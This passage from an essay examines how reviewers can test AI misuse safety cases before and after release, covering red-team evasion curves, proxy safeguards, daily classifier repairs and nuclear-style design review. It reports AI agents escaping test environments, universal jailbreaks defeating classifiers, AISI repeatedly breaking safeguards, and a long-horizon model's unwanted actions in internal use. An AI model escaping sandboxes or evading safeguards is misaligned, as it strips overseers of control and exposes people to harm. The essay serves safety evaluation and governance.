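| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without defences | 20 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Defence that adds 60 days | 80 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Defence that adds 20 days | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

If the developer will accept at most 0.5 extra successes a year, the first defence passes, because it adds 0.26. If a late change to a classifier then cuts the evasion time from 60 days to 20, the product adds 0.76 and fails. So the developer can only find out whether she meets the threshold by testing the version she will ship.

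But the other figures matter just as much, and none of them depends on the defence. If experts estimated that 40 people a year would try, the first defence would add 0.52 successes and fail, even with the same classifier. Reviewers can dispute the experts' estimate before the classifier exists.

The developer can also work backwards from her threshold. To stay within 0.5 extra successes, she needs a defence that delays attackers enough that no more than 27% would persist, which in this example means adding somewhere between 20 and 60 days. She could publish this target before testing starts to give reviewers a pass mark, which OpenAI didn't do for GPT-5.6.

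Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. A developer can compensate for the uncertainty by assuming the worst at each step, but they warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

### Sorting the claims by when reviewers can test them

The full argument contains about a dozen claims. The table sorts the main ones by the earliest point at which a test would give reviewers useful information.

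| Claim | Evidence in the example | When reviewers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only through one pathway | Experts' reading of tests of what the model can do | Before the defence exists, and again if the model becomes more capable |
| The harmful requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Before the defence exists |
| The testers are more competent than novices, as well resourced and properly motivated | Their credentials, pay and lack of shares in the company | Before the red team starts |
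| The estimate of the time lost to bans is cautious | A separate test of the identity checks | Once the account rules and identity checks are settled |
| The uplift model doesn't understate risk | Expert judgement | Its assumptions early, its result only with the final evasion curve |
| The defence under test is a cautious stand-in for the deployed one | A list of the differences between them | When the final version exists |
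| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Reasons why it wouldn't behave differently | Partly early, then with the final model and in use |
| Risk will stay below the threshold for the next month | The evasion curve and the uplift model | With the final version, and repeatedly after release |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies | In rehearsal before release, but fully only in use |
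| The defences will stay in place | Written commitments | Only in use |

The argument needs all these claims to hold, so reviewers who refute one early can send the whole case back, however well the finished defence works. For example, if novices could do as much damage through a second pathway, the red team might find that the defence blocks the first one, but the damage would still be possible. Reviewers can't approve the case this early, but they can save the developer months of collecting evidence for an argument that would fail.

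The set of requests is a good place to start, especially where many routes lead to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to innocent work, such as certain kinds of malware. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with harder or more obviously malicious tasks. Reviewers could check the set by asking a second group of experts to write their own requests without seeing it. If the second group thinks of many steps that the set leaves out, it isn't ready.

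The set of requests also becomes less useful with reuse, because a developer who tests continuously will eventually give testers requests they have already fulfilled. A tester who knows the right answer can see where the model's version is wrong and keep pressing. Clymer and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to show every tester the answers in advance. This makes the attack easier than it would be for a real novice, but it treats new and experienced testers alike.

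Reviewers can check the testers' incentives by reading their contracts. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for the risk they demonstrate and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. Competence is harder to judge from documents, so reviewers could give the team an older defence with known weaknesses and see how long the team takes to break it.

### Writing the argument before choosing the tests

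Google DeepMind's proposal connects the tests to the argument more directly. Shah and colleagues would write a detailed argument once the defences are in place, then identify its assumptions and look for flaws in them. A red team that finds a new jailbreak has disproved one assumption, that the model's refusal training holds.

They distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't do enough harm to need a defence. Reviewers can test that claim before anybody builds a defence, though later training may make the model more capable. In a "red teamed" case, the model is dangerous without its defences, so the developer has to show that they work. Clymer and colleagues' example is of the second kind.

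Shah and colleagues wait for the defences before writing the argument, which seems later than necessary. The developer could draft it once she knows what the defence is for, and leave gaps for results that need a finished version. The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues apply them, roughly follow this order in five steps. The developer describes the attacker and the harm, describes the defences, tests them, arranges for testing to continue after release, and explains why this is enough.

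Drafting the argument first also makes it harder for a developer to change the standard after seeing the results. If she has already written that attackers must need 60 days, she can't easily decide later that 20 is enough.

### When the tested defence is a stand-in

Clymer and colleagues allow tests on "proxy safeguards", which are similar to the deployed defence, and ask the developer to show that the proxy is no stronger than the real one. An early version could serve as the proxy, but the developer can't compare it with the final version until that exists. The configuration problem in the copy of GPT-5.5 that AISI received shows that even a late comparison can fail.

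In the example, the proxy differs from the real defence only in how often the developer makes repairs. In use, she updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours, while in the test she also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers. Without the extra updates, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The experts assume that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day, so in real use he would have used at most three by the time the repair arrived.

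More frequent repairs make the tested defence stronger than the deployed one, so this proxy is cautious only if the three-answer limit is right. The limit may be wrong, because an attacker who expects his jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has a good reason to ask all 100 questions today and save the answers. He might be unable to do so if each question depended on the result of an earlier experiment. Experts could judge whether that is the case from the details of the project. Reviewers could question the three-answer limit before the defence exists, even though it supports a claim about the final version.

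A proxy can also mislead because of how the model behaves. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures came from the model's own unwanted actions rather than from jailbreaks, but they contradict the same sort of claim, that the model will behave in use as it did in testing.

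### Rehearsing repairs

The developer in the example promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily and used a simulation to judge whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the defences useless. With their example settings, the annual risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak, because the novices still have to do the work. A developer who reacts within one month would have time to repair the defence or restrict access.

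Reviewers can examine this simulation before launch. They might question its assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the risk would pass the threshold sooner.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that developers practise responding to new risks before release. A reviewer could give the repair team an unfamiliar jailbreak without warning and time how long the team takes to notice, reproduce and block it. To get more evidence from each jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving several variations of it to different testers. These variations matter most for a good defence, because its testers rarely find a jailbreak for the developer to practise on.

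A rehearsal can show that a repair is too slow, but not that the developer will be fast enough after release, when several reports may arrive at once and a stricter classifier would annoy paying customers. She may also hesitate to restrict access to a popular product, although the whole safety case depends on her willingness to do so. Reviewers can test that willingness only by observing what she does when the need arises.

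### When the defence changes every day

The daily updates create a more basic difficulty. Over a month, the developer will use about 30 versions of the assistant and the classifiers. A tester who works every weekday for four weeks attacks 20 of them, so his evasion curve doesn't describe any single version. Clymer and colleagues accept this and conclude that a safety case is "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

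There is a good argument for assessing the whole process, including the daily repairs, because a real attacker faces the same changing defence as the tester. If getting past it takes 60 days, he will meet about 60 versions, and the repairs are part of what slows him down. Nobody can measure that evasion time against a single version, which lasts only a day. A test against a frozen copy would leave out the repairs and might make the defence look much weaker than it is.

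Reviewers can also test parts of a process by timing the repairs, reading the records of earlier breaks and comparing last month's risk forecast with what happened. Clymer and colleagues think developers should generally test continuously, for instance through a bug bounty, because it is hard to estimate how the risk changes between occasional tests.

The opposing argument is that a reviewer has nothing definite to refute while the defence keeps changing. If he breaks one version, the developer can reply that the next one has a repair, or that the process is working as intended. She could continue like this indefinitely even if every version had a serious weakness, and AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that this is possible. The evidence that the defences will keep working is also fairly weak in the example, where the developer mainly points to her own policies and commitments.

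The updates also retrain the assistant and the classifiers. Retraining would normally require a new search for attacks, but no developer could do a thorough one every night.

The process argument is strong enough to justify daily repairs, but reviewers need more definite evidence before they can rely on it. The developer could keep a copy of every version and let reviewers attack a random sample. Suppose they attack five of a month's 30 versions and break none. If 12 of the 30 were breakable, they would still have about a 6% chance of picking five sound ones. If only three were breakable, they would need to attack 19 versions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore shows whether the process usually produces sound versions, but ruling out a few breakable ones takes a great deal of work.

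The developer could also state in advance what would count against the process. For example, the safety case might fail if a skilled team breaks two successive monthly samples in under 20 hours, or if any serious repair takes longer than a month. A reviewer could then check the case against these criteria even though the defence kept changing.

### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose a system for keeping a safety case up to date. They note that developers in other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and don't revise it often, partly because revising it by hand is expensive. Their method, which comes from work on self-driving cars, links the claims in a case to indicators that the developer keeps measuring. When an indicator shows that a claim may no longer hold, the developer can see which parts of the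 argument to review.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the indicators might include the latest evasion time and the average time to repair a jailbreak. If the developer retrained the assistant, the claim that the tested defence resembles the deployed one would be flagged for review, but the description of the attacker would not. The developer would therefore not have to review the whole case after every update.

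However, the system only flags claims that need new evidence, and somebody still has to collect it. If a nightly update flags the current risk estimate but the red team reports once a month, the estimate will be out of date nearly all the time. An indicator can also miss a problem that nobody thought to measure. Cârlan and colleagues consider a correct initial argument essential, particularly for the most severe risks, so their approach still requires a careful review before launch.

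### How nuclear regulators review a design in stages

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases come from older industries. Nuclear regulators have long had to review the safety case for a reactor before the reactor is finished, because changing it afterwards would be extremely expensive.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. The company submits a design reference, which lists the documents that define the design at a stated date. The regulator examines the basic safety claims first, then the supporting arguments and the detailed evidence. The company can still change the design, but it has to record each change, assess how much it matters for safety and update the safety case.

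After regulators accept a reactor design, an operator still needs a site licence and further approvals before running a reactor, with a more complete safety case at each stage of the project. Once the plant is running, the operator has to review its safety, usually every ten years. Regulators can also accept a design provisionally. In December 2011 they did this for the EPR, a French design, and listed the issues its makers still had to resolve. They gave full acceptance a year later.

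A design reference is looser than a freeze because the company can keep changing the design, but everyone knows which version the regulator examined and what has changed since. An AI developer could do something similar by recording the exact version of every part of the defence when testing starts. Reviewers could approve the threat pathway and the requests against that reference, and keep a list of claims that must wait for the final version.

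For a service that changes daily, the reference could include the update procedure. The developer might commit to adding only confirmed jailbreaks to the training data, keeping the thresholds within a stated range and running certain checks before each update goes live. An update within those limits wouldn't need a new review, but a new base model would. As under Common Criteria, the developer would also have to compare each month's version with the original reference.

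AI developers couldn't copy this in full, for the same reasons as with Common Criteria. A full assessment takes too long, and the effect of retraining a classifier is hard to predict. AI developers also have to worry that thousands of people will share new ways to make a defence fail, which reactor designers don't.

### When the model is still being trained

During training, the developer is still deliberately changing the model, so there is no finished version to test. OpenAI addressed this case in September 2026, after its own AI agents had escaped from their test environments. The defences here mainly stop the model itself from doing harm. They include sandboxes (the sealed environments in which the model practises) and systems that monitor what it does.

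OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run for a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

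The safety case has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, but the company can gather evidence from earlier or smaller versions. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has also advised developers to use checkpoints from frontier training runs to repeatedly attack their sandboxes and any services the model could reach.

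These checkpoints are proxies for the attacker, whereas Clymer and colleagues' proxy stands in for the defence. The finished model will probably be better at escaping than any earlier checkpoint, so a sandbox that holds a checkpoint halfway through training may not hold the finished model. The developer therefore has to repeat the test as the model improves. It would be sensible to schedule each test by how much more capable the model has become since the last one, and to pause training until the results are in.

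*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case, and any of those leaders can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

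This is a definite test of an argument about an unfinished model. The dissenter can attack the written claims, and everyone knows in advance that a new flaw may stop the run. It is also much stricter than allowing a month for repairs, as Clymer and colleagues do, partly because a company can pause training without cutting off its customers. But the dissenter works for the same company and may find it hard to oppose a run that coworkers have spent months on. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case, which could help if the auditors are independent.

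A safety case for training doesn't carry over to release. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover using the model inside the company or releasing it to the public. In November, OpenAI described research, internal use and public release as three stages that rely on different protections. During research, the company depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the model to behave well. The model has more access in later stages, so its behaviour matters more. Evidence that a sandbox held during training therefore does little to show that a product is safe once customers connect it to their own files and accounts.

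OpenAI's leaders have since suggested tying the safety case to what the model can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If so, a model could become dangerous before its perplexity triggered a new case, unless the other evaluations caught it.

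In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to using safety cases to decide whether a company may deploy a model. He thinks such a check may come too late, since a company can create danger before deployment, for example by letting others steal its research. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this by requiring a safety case during training, although a company with poor security could still have its research stolen in the meantime.

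He also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects companies under pressure to rely on unprincipled judgements and get approval anyway. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is more favourable to OpenAI's guidelines, but also doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

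The uplift model relies on experts' guesses about how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will persist. This is a serious problem for both early and late reviews, because those guesses stay just as uncertain after the developer freezes the defence. An early review at least lets outsiders dispute them before the company has a finished model ready to sell.
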